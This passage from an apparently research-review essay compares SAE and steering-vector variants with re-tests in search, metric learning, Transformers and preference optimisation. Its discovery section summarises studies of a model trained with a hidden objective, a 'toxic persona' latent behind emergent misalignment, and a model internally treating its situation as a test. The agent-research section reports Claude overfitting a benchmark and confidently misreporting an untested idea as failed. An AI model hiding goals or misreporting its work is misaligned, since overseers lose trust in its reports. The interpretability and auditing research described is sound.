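Instability between training runs matters little to someone who trains a probe on whatever latents are available, but more to someone looking for a rare, unexpected concept. Suppose such a concept appears in three out of ten training runs. An auditor who trained one SAE would miss it 70 per cent of the time, and one who trained four would still miss it about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴).

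A latent can also be easy to describe but a poor guide to what the model will do. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the model's output scores changed. If the latent had one consistent effect, the changes would all point in the same direction, but they rarely did in ReLU, TopK or Matryoshka SAEs. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than latents involved in operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

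The design did affect how many latents a fact involved. In SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, the standard RAVEL procedure for changing a city's country selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE, 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE and 2,828 in the TopK SAE. The newer variants therefore concentrate the information better, but thousands of latents for one kind of fact is still far from one latent per concept.

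### Discovering unknown concepts

Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests use the wrong task. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can only detect a concept that someone has already thought of, whereas an SAE needs no labels and might reveal a concept nobody was looking for. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend considering supervised methods when the concept is known, and describe SAEs as exploratory.

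Two studies from 2025 support this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated why a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. They compared SAE latents before and after the training and found several that had become more active, including one for a "toxic persona", which they had no label for when they started. Strengthening this latent made the model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour.

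In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, attacks through ordinary conversation and searches of the training data. The fourth team had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data. SAEs helped, but they were not the only way to find the goal.

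Both studies show that SAEs can help with discovery, but neither tested whether an older SAE variant would have found the same thing.

Simpler methods can be competitive even for exploration. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using SAEs to find misleading correlations and badly labelled datasets, which is a kind of discovery. The SAEs looked useful at first, but simple baselines gave similar results.

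SAEs also have a new alternative that needs no labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines. The method takes much more compute than an SAE because it needs two further language models. Its training also does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

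### The return to neurons

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. In late 2026, several groups argued that this judgement was too pessimistic. If they are right, the model's own neurons are the simplest alternative to an SAE's learned dictionary.

These neurons sit in the model's feed-forward layers, which are also called MLP layers. Each one adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly it fires:

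h ← h + Σ aᵢwᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its vector. The sum has the same form as an SAE's Dz, so each feed-forward layer already contains a dictionary. It has no reconstruction error, and nobody has to train it or choose a seed.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, that earlier work misjudged neurons by looking only at what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the Bible's fourth Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both cases, though the prompts look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually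 requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

This could explain why neurons did much worse than SAE latents in the early test by Cunningham and colleagues. A description of when the "John" neuron fires would miss what its two uses have in common.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues more broadly that researchers adopted increasingly elaborate reconstruction methods because they believed networks were tangled, and that they could have studied the network directly. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. By contrast, the median neuron in the 2023 study by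 Bricken and colleagues, which used a small one-layer model, scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

Cammarata warns against relying on the 90 per cent figure because it depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes and on what counts as one concept. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as one concept that branched out, but a stricter judge could count several.

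In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report more precise measurements. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Using written descriptions of neurons, a judge model could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

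The sparsity result looks less impressive across a range of models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model therefore needs thousands of neurons per layer, whereas an SAE typically uses tens or hundreds of latents.

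The comparison is unfair to neurons in one respect, because this test prunes all the layers at once, while most SAE tests replace the activation at a single layer. Neurons do better when researchers look for circuits, the parts of a model that produce one particular answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons described these circuits as sparsely as SAEs did.

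In practical work, neurons have much the same strengths and weaknesses as SAEs. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The auditing result matters most here because the strongest remaining argument for SAEs is that they are useful for discovery.

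### What a better variant would be worth

A new SAE variant is useful for detecting a known concept with labelled examples only if it matches a linear probe, however much it improves on the previous SAE. On the harmful-intent task, the linear probe was already nearly perfect, so even an ideal SAE could hardly have done better. BatchTopK reconstructs better than ReLU, but that is no reason to use either for this kind of detection.

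A better variant could help much more with discovery, but the usual metrics hardly measure this, because sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL all start from concepts that researchers chose in advance. Low absorption and stability between seeds probably matter more to an auditor. Absorption can hide a pattern, since a general latent fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover, and Matryoshka has a large lead in reducing it. TopK was less stable between seeds than the ReLU SAE it replaced. It isn't clear from the present evidence that the variants with the best reconstruction are the best for discovery.

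The work on neurons does not settle whether researchers still need a learned dictionary. A feed-forward neuron describes what one layer adds, while an SAE on the residual stream also covers what attention layers and earlier layers contributed. The 90 per cent estimate comes from Cammarata's own group, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished architectures.

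A fair test would give auditors models with hidden behaviours and equal resources, then compare how often they find the behaviours using a ReLU SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, the model's own neurons or natural language autoencoders. If the two SAEs did equally well, the Matryoshka design would have added nothing for this purpose, however much better it scores on other measures. If the neurons did as well as both SAEs, auditors could skip training an SAE.

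## Which variants later work kept, and what the effort cost

If a variant is a real improvement, other researchers should eventually use it, so later use is evidence that does not depend on any benchmark. This evidence is only observational, because researchers also choose a method because its code is available, a well-known laboratory released it, or they invented it themselves.

A paper can cite a variant, compare against it or depend on it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, cite BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs but study plain TopK. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, compare their design with Matryoshka and build it on the BatchTopK encoder. They wanted latents that carry information from one token to the next, which ordinary SAEs cannot do, so they gave each latent a running state:

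state now = λ × previous state + (1 − λ) × z

Here z is the BatchTopK activation for the current token, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, learned separately for each latent. With λ = 0.9, about a third of an activation's contribution remains after ten tokens (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Another sparse encoder could probably have supplied z, so the use of BatchTopK here shows that it was convenient and good enough, not that it was the best choice.

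### The Gemma Scope releases

JumpReLU owes much of its use to Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection for the Gemma 2 models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs for the main release, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity. They chose JumpReLU because earlier tests had shown a "slight Pareto improvement" (better fidelity at the same sparsity) and because it lets the number of active latents vary. The choice was not an independent endorsement, since all seven JumpReLU authors were among the ten who wrote *Gemma Scope*.

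After the release, people could use JumpReLU without choosing it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to find the best latent for a given concept in a dictionary of 131,072 latents. The dictionary came from Gemma Scope, so it used JumpReLU. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* fine-tunes existing SAEs, and for GPT-2 small it started from ReLU and TopK SAEs because nobody had released a JumpReLU one.

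In 2025 the team released a second collection, for the Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, kept JumpReLU and gave the same reason as before, but they changed how they trained it:

- They replaced the plain sparsity penalty with one on the squared distance from a target L0, as an appendix to the JumpReLU paper had suggested.
- They added a penalty on latents that fire very often, a weakness of the original JumpReLU SAEs. An aggressive version of the penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens.
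- They used Matryoshka training, which reduces feature absorption.

McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a few of the SAEs on the model's predictions. The SAEs are the best example so far of variants adding up, because each of the three changes repairs a known weakness and all three work together in one SAE. They are weaker evidence about how much each change helps, because the main evaluation does not compare the finished SAEs with versions that lack one of the changes. McDougall and colleagues list as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting, in which a general latent breaks into several specific ones as the dictionary grows.

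The choice of Matryoshka is still some evidence in its favor, since it takes longer to train and the team must have thought the benefit worth the extra time. But Neel Nanda was an author of both papers. The team also wrote that it was "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" than about using SAEs on real problems.

### Defaults in training software

Researchers who train their own SAEs can choose more freely, but software influences them too. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens software library, labels JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka as state of the art, and ReLU, TopK and Gated as legacy designs. It recommends Matching Pursuit mainly to people who study SAE design, partly because it can be 10 to 100 times slower. OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs*, the guide to another library, also lists JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the usual choices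 in modern SAEs.

These labels only partly match the test results, since TopK reconstructed slightly better than JumpReLU in SAEBench. Ease of use explains some of the difference in popularity, because a user training a BatchTopK SAE only has to choose k. According to Decode Research, JumpReLU may be the better design, but its original training method needs more tuning and ideally at least 2 billion tokens.

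Anthropic, which also uses JumpReLU, published an easier way to train it. In outline, the new penalty is

λ Σ tanh(cz)

The function tanh is 0 at zero and levels off at 1. With c = 4, an activation of 0.1 adds about 0.38 to the sum and an activation of 1 adds 0.999, so the sum is close to a count of the active latents but changes smoothly. The SAELens developers found this version easier to train. But Anthropic had released no code or benchmarks with it. Other researchers had mostly ignored it, according to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post announcing SAELens support for the method. So a useful variant can go unused for reasons unrelated to its quality.

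Counting saved SAEs by type would also be misleading, because SAELens saves BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs. The count would overstate how many SAEs were trained with JumpReLU.

Disuse also doesn't prove that a variant was redundant. Few people now train Gated SAEs, but the designs that replaced them still use the idea behind them, which is to choose latents separately from setting their sizes. Lieberum and colleagues describe this separation as an advantage of both TopK and JumpReLU.

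### What papers from 2026 build on

Lamsiyah and colleagues counted SAE studies, and Yang and colleagues counted steering methods. These counts show how many variants researchers publish, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many are reused.

A small sample can show how much the three relations differ. The table covers the main experiments of eight SAE papers from 2026, including *Aligned Training* (2026), which offers a new way to train existing designs. A paper depends on a design if its method or main measurement uses SAEs of that type. It compares a design if it tests the design alongside others without building on it. This is a convenience sample, and half of the papers mainly test several existing designs.

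| Paper | Depends on | Compares |
|---|---|---|
| *Aligned Training* | ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK | – |
| Luo and colleagues | BatchTopK | Matryoshka, Temporal |
| Huang and colleagues | TopK | – |
| Tan and colleagues | JumpReLU | – |
| Cao and colleagues | SpaDE | ReLU, Gated, P-annealing, TopK, BatchTopK |
| Ghosh and colleagues | – | ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | – | ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Matching Pursuit |
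| Korznikov and colleagues | – | ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka |

At least seven of the eight papers mention BatchTopK, but only two build on it. Four compare Matryoshka with other designs and none builds on it, although Gemma Scope 2 does. Gated appears only in the comparison by Cao and colleagues, who also introduced a modified version of SpaDE, a design that activates latents by their distance from learned prototypes.

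Researchers can depend on a design without thinking it is the best. Huang and colleagues chose TopK because its exact cut-off for every input let them measure how close each latent came to being dropped. TopK was the most useful design for that purpose, though SAELens calls it legacy.

Difference in means has become a standard component of steering methods, including newer ones such as Spherical Steering and Selective Steering. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent methods for steering image generators that also use it. The paper cites CAA, so a citation count would count it towards CAA's influence, but its own study doesn't depend on CAA. The study steers a model of particle collisions along a direction found from the gradients of a particle's mass.

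Akar's thesis depends on difference in means. It searches for a string of text that, when added to a prompt, has the same effect as a steering vector. One of its vectors makes the model answer in German and is the average difference between German and English versions of the same exchanges. The thesis only needed a vector that worked, so a better one would have made little difference to its question. Many uses of difference in means are probably like this, so the method's popularity is good evidence that it takes little effort and works well enough, but weak evidence that newer methods are no better.

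### The cost of a variant

Variants require very different amounts of effort. Bussmann and colleagues presented BatchTopK in a short workshop paper with three authors, one of them unaffiliated, and with support from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The paper's published comparisons need about two dozen sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whereas SAEBench needed more than 200.

Gemma Scope used over 20 per cent as much computing power as training GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of disk space for stored activations. Storing them let the team retrain SAEs at other sparsity levels without running the language model again. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much. Most of this effort was due to the size of the public release rather than the JumpReLU variant, since any other design would also have needed the activations.

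Testing a variant can cost more than inventing it. On SynthSAEBench, training one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100. On real language models, Chanin estimates that properly evaluating one design change can easily cost over $1,000 in compute, because noisy metrics make it necessary to test several seeds and L0 values. Papers seldom report how much time researchers spent on a variant, so the total is unknown, though it may well be the larger expense in a small field.

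A variant can also be worth the effort without improving any score. Suppose that hitting a target L0 takes three trial runs with a plain sparsity penalty but only one with BatchTopK. If 500 people each train one SAE, BatchTopK saves them 1,000 runs, about forty times as many as the original paper needed. The 500 people and the three runs are invented, but the example shows why a convenient variant with average scores may be more useful than one that scores slightly better but is hard to use.

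### Training and checking

Small variants are also good practice for new researchers, because they have a clear baseline and produce a result within weeks. Bussmann was first author of the BatchTopK paper and, three months later, of the Matryoshka paper, which built on it and tackled a harder problem. This does not show that the first project made the second possible, and a new researcher could learn many of the same skills by replicating an existing result.

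Researchers who propose a new variant replicate some earlier work, because they have to train the older designs as baselines. Luo and colleagues retrained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on two language models, and *Aligned Training* did the same with ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK. These checks are weaker evidence than a neutral comparison, because the researchers want their own variant to beat the baseline.

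Work on an old design can also uncover a fault that the usual scores don't show. Huang and colleagues measured how often a TopK SAE latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. For rare latents in GPT-2, this probability fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. Rare latents tended to be close to the cut-off, so a small change in wording could stop them from firing. A new training objective raised the probability by 8.8 percentage points on texts not used to choose it. The problem matters to anyone who uses a TopK SAE to monitor a rare concept, even if the proposed fix is not widely adopted.

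### Variants invented by AI agents

*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, March 2026) describes giving the language model Claude Opus 4.6 the task of raising SAE scores on SynthSAEBench. In each round, Claude picked an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result. It raised the best F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the score of a logistic regression trained on the true labels. The average similarity between learned and true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

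Some of the changes came from Chanin's own code or suggestions, such as starting with a high k and lowering it during training. Claude found others itself. The most striking came from a 2010 paper on a method called LISTA, which Chanin had not heard of. An ordinary SAE encodes each activation once. The new encoder also encodes the error that remains and uses the result to correct its first answer, roughly as follows:

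z ← select(z + ηW(h − ĥ))

The number η sets the size of the correction, and "select" is the BatchTopK rule. With more than three rounds of correction, the method explained more of the variance but tracked the true features less well, much as Matching Pursuit had.

The gains have not yet carried over to language models. The LISTA encoder seemed to fail on them with η = 0.3, and with smaller values Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise. Chanin suspects that Claude had partly fitted its design to one artificial dataset. Another researcher reported in the comments that agents had reached an F1 score of 0.989 with a different change, a rule that drops a latent when removing it would hardly affect the reconstruction. Because both scores are so high, F1 can do little to distinguish further designs.

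Agents can test far more ideas than people can, so they are also more likely to select a lucky score. A commenter who had automated the design of probes wrote that a large early gain in that project had come from "climbing randomness". Chanin agreed that much automated research would have this problem, but argued that the research would be worthwhile even if nine ideas in ten were noise. Claude also made the opposite mistake, confidently reporting that an idea did not work when a bug had kept it from being tested.

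Better procedures can reduce both errors. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a general system for automated research from Sakana AI. When the system drafts a task, it keeps the data for the final evaluation separate from the data that guide the search. It then removes the winning program's changes one at a time to see which matter, and can repeat these tests with several seeds.

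Agents still have weak judgement. On the SAE search task that Tan and colleagues designed, the best of ten agents scored 65.8, while latents chosen by experts scored 85.6. Agents also often misread their own measurements. Those with higher general ability did better (rank correlation 0.80), so the gap will probably shrink as agents improve.

Cheap ideas shift the cost to testing. If a share p of the proposed variants are real improvements, then on average

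cost per real improvement = (cost of proposing + cost of testing) / p

If proposals are free, each test costs $1,000, and a tested idea has a 10% chance of being a real improvement (p = 0.1), each real improvement costs $10,000. The true figure would be higher, because this assumes that the test is always right. If screening ideas on artificial data first raised p to 0.3, the figure would fall to about $3,300 plus the cost of the screening. Researchers do not yet know how much screening raises p, since the LISTA encoder passed that kind of screening but then did not show a clear gain on language models.

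## What other machine learning fields found when they re-tested their variants

SAEs and steering vectors have been popular for only about three years, so nobody can yet say which of their variants will last. Older fields had similar surges of variants, and researchers later re-tested the results or compared them over many years.

### Search engines

*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected the scores that search researchers had published since 1998, covering 108 papers from two leading conferences. All the papers used document collections from TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. Many reported that a new technique significantly beat a baseline, but scores on the main task, finding documents that match a query, showed no upward trend over the decade. Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues give the main figures in a companion paper, *Relative Significance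 is Insufficient*.

Only three of the 108 papers beat the best system from the original TREC evaluation. On one collection, the free search engine Terrier scored 0.248 for mean average precision, which measures how highly a system ranks relevant documents. Only four results published since Terrier's release in 2005 were better. Papers could report gains without moving the field forward because they started from weak baselines. A technique that raises a score from 0.18 to 0.21, for example, may significantly improve on its baseline and still do worse than free software. The papers also used 83 different test collections, which made the lack of progress hard to notice.

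Later accounts made the result sound bleaker than it was. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) point out in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* that the best TREC systems often used a long description of what the user wanted, while many of the papers used only a short title. Among systems that used titles, on every collection more than one published result beat the TREC record, and on some collections most did. The 2009 survey itself found steady gains on one task, a type of web search.

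Armstrong and colleagues also tested whether common techniques still helped when combined in one search engine. On average they did, but the benefit of each depended on which others were switched on. Kharazmi and colleagues repeated the test with newer techniques. These included six that make search results more varied, which they applied to 71 existing systems. Techniques that significantly improved a weak system did not reliably improve a strong one, and some strong systems got worse. Testing on several weak systems instead of one did not solve the problem.

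The 2009 survey led to workshops on reproducible research, and by 2014 other researchers had beaten the best older systems with carefully tuned models. But Kharazmi and colleagues found that weak baselines were still common, and Lin (2018) complained that search researchers still chose convenient results to compare against.

### Image retrieval

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a user can search with a picture. Two classic loss functions, contrastive and triplet, do this by pulling matching images together and pushing others apart. Later papers proposed many variants and often reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss.

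In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim re-tested the two classic losses and 12 newer methods. They used the same network and image processing for every method, gave each one 50 rounds of automatic tuning on separate validation data, and averaged the results of ten final training runs. The table shows the percentage of images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

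| Dataset | Contrastive | Triplet | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 68.1 | 64.2 | 67.7 |
| Cars196 (cars) | 81.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| SOP (products) | 73.1 | 72.7 | 76.2 |

The gains over the contrastive loss are real on two of the three datasets, since the 95 per cent intervals are at most 0.43 points either way, but they are relative improvements of 4 or 5 per cent, not 100. The best methods on cars and products, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face recognition. The large gains reported in metric learning papers were mostly false, and those papers missed this small real one because they had consistently left face recognition losses out of their comparisons.

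Much of the false progress seems to come from one weak implementation from 2016. It used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, so a batch of 32 images gave 16 of the 496 possible pairs. It also set the triplet loss margin to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Later papers copied the low scores instead of running the classic losses again.

Some papers also compared methods that used different networks. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scored 7.6 points higher than GoogleNet on the bird images, a difference twice as large as the largest gain in the table. Most papers used no validation data and reported the best accuracy measured on the test images during training.

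In the re-test by Musgrave and colleagues, the N-Pairs loss of 2016 did worse than the contrastive loss on two of the three datasets. It still became important in self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels. Musgrave and colleagues note that it also goes by the names InfoNCE and NT-Xent in that field. A variant that brings no improvement on one task may therefore still be useful on another.

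### Changes to the Transformer

Nearly all current language models use the Transformer, an architecture from 2017. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed modifications to it in one codebase. They trained each modified model with the same settings, kept most of the models close in size to a 223-million-parameter baseline, and tested them on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

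Most modifications did not help. Of the 51 variants in the published results, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838, and only eight beat it by more than 0.02. Five of those eight are versions of one small change, the gated linear unit, which multiplies together two transformed copies of the input in the feed-forward layer. The other three had about two to five times as many parameters as the baseline.

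The fixed settings put any modification that needed different ones at a disadvantage. Narang and colleagues checked this for one design, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 other configurations. Its loss after a short training run fell from 2.40 to 2.265 but stayed above the baseline's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. Several of the modifications that helped came from the same codebase as the re-test, which suggests that some gains depend on details of the surrounding software.

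Most of the changes that helped without extra compute were small, although the study is often taken as evidence against small variants. SwiGLU, a gated unit, lowered the loss to 1.789. RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale activations, lowered it to 1.821 and made training 5 per cent faster. Both later became standard in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, according to Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*.

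Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 modifications, most of them newer, on models of 1.2 billion parameters. The baseline averaged 48.3 per cent on 12 tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points between training runs. After a correction for the number of tests, only Softpick and HybridNorm were significantly better than the baseline, by 0.9 and 0.7 points. At 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts.

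Even those two successes are uncertain, because the noise estimate comes from only three baseline runs. A direct comparison of three Softpick runs with the three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, which the same correction raises to about 0.10. But all seven promising modifications that finished training at the larger size beat the baseline there, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They share a single baseline run, so an unlucky baseline run would make all seven look better than they are, but several of the small gains may well be real.

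The study also shows that validation loss can be a poor proxy for task accuracy. A modification called sigmoid attention had a validation loss only 2.4 per cent above the baseline's, but its accuracy on the tasks was 16 points lower.

### Preference optimisation

The closest comparison within alignment is preference optimisation, the training on better and worse answers that RePS applies to steering vectors. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, trains the whole model this way without needing a separate reward model. Its loss for each pair of answers is

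loss = −log σ(β[r(y₊) − r(y₋)])

r(y) = log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. π(y) is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and π_ref(y) is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training. The score r(y) measures how much more or less likely the answer has become. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two answers' scores. If r is 2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one, the gap is 5. With β = 0.1, the scaled gap is 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47.

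Many variants followed, including these four:

- IPO replaces the loss with (gap − 1/(2β))², so training aims for a gap of a fixed size instead of widening it forever.
- SimPO drops the frozen copy, averages the log-probability over the answer's tokens, and asks for a minimum gap.
- ORPO scores an answer by its odds, π(y)/(1 − π(y)), and combines preference training with ordinary fine-tuning in one stage.
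- KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad, so it does not need pairs.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight such methods, though not KTO, in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They started every method from the same fine-tuned model and usually tried at least six values of β and several learning rates. The table shows how often each method's 8-billion-parameter Llama model won on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The middle column shows whether the loss depends on the gap between the two answers or scores each answer separately.

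| Method | Loss based on | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 2.6 |
| DPO | gap | 19.0 |
| IPO | gap | 19.1 |
| SimPO | gap | 21.5 |
| ORPO | gap | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | separate scores | 17.3 |
| Cal-DPO | separate scores | 15.2 |
| NCA | separate scores | 15.1 |
| ASFT | separate scores | 13.5 |

The intervals extend about 1.5 to 2 points either way, so the four methods based on the gap are hard to tell apart. All four beat the other group, and the same split appeared with a Mistral model. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the methods were too close to separate clearly. Most of the changes made little difference, but the choice between a gap and separate scores mattered on two of the three models, so the title slightly overstates the result.

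Tuning often mattered more than the choice of method. ASFT and ORPO originally had no β parameter. On a summarisation task, adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, whereas seven of the eight tuned methods finished within 2.4 points of one another. ORPO was promoted as a one-stage method, but it also did better with a separate fine-tuning stage first. In a separate test on the larger Llama model, adding that stage raised its ArenaHard win rate from 8.4 to 15.3 per cent, close to DPO's 17.5.

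The comparison reports each method's best result over the settings tried, so a method tried with more settings has more chances of a lucky score. On the Mistral model, for example, ORPO had 11 values of β and DPO only six. However, averaging the scores from each method's three best settings on the 8-billion-parameter model left the two groups just as clearly separated, so luck probably doesn't explain the main finding.

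### Evidence that small gains do accumulate

Small improvements have added up in other areas of computing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of chess and Go programs, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem solver. The survey found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as better hardware, mostly through small, steady steps. Grace warned that the figures were probably optimistic, since fields with good measurements and fast progress are easier to notice.

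Solvers for logic puzzles known as SAT problems allow a more direct test, because researchers can run old solvers on new computers and new solvers on old ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes such a test covering about 20 years. New solvers on old computers solved about as many problems as old solvers on new computers.

For language models, the same paper estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by training small models with and without well-known improvements and measuring how much computing power each improvement saved. They then extended the trends to the computing budgets of notable 2023 models and got a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

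| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data ("Chinchilla" scaling) | 3.7× | 16% |
| Smaller changes combined | 2.6× | 12% |

By this estimate, two large changes account for 88 per cent of the progress and the smaller ones for about 12 per cent, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Individually, most of the smaller changes cut the computing power needed by less than half, and a few of them provided most of the group's combined gain.

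This split depends heavily on scale. The small changes helped by about the same factor at every size tested, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. Small changes therefore make up a larger share of progress for someone with a modest budget. All the tested changes together, including the move to Transformers, made small models only 7.9 times as efficient.

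The total is very uncertain. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and changing the difference between the two scaling trends by a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the small-scale results held fixed. The two large changes still account for most of the total across that range. But the estimate is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues say that many small improvements they did not test could explain part of the gap.

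*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason the big gains appear at large scale. Developers' budgets were growing quickly, so they may have looked for algorithms that suited large budgets. If so, the pattern partly reflects what researchers chose to work on, and small changes might have contributed more if budgets had stayed flat.

Gundlach and colleagues also tested whether gains compound. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement on the small models, but they measured 7.9-fold, so the improvements accumulated but overlapped. Measuring only efficiency also misses some benefits. RMSNorm, for example, saves little computing power but makes training more stable.

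### Why the gains vanished, and where they lasted

Weak baselines caused false progress in both search and metric learning. Lin contrasts search with language processing, where papers copy a shared table of earlier results and add their own. A shared table makes it harder to leave out strong competing methods, but, as metric learning shows, if one early entry is wrong, every later paper that copies it repeats the error.

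Unequal tuning has a similar effect, since authors spend more time tuning their own method. Re-tests have dealt with this in two ways. Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same settings, which takes little computing but favours methods that suit the baseline's settings. Musgrave and colleagues and Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method, which is fairer but takes much more computing. Gorbatovski and colleagues' study of preference optimisation took about 651 days of computing on a single graphics processor.

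Selecting results on the test set is harder to spot because each paper's numbers can be accurate. The error is reporting the best of many scores as if it were typical. This resembles the noisy selection that Chanin's audit found in SAE benchmarks.

Gains lasted where people could compare whole systems on the same problems, as with SAT solvers. Speech recognition researchers also charted their field's best accuracy over many years. Kharazmi and colleagues contrast this with search, where TREC recorded the best scores but few authors or reviewers used them. Music retrieval researchers kept similar charts, noticed that some tasks had stopped improving, and moved on to others. SwiGLU and RMSNorm lasted partly because they fit into an existing Transformer without slowing it down, so developers could keep them while changing other parts.

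### How far this applies to SAEs and steering

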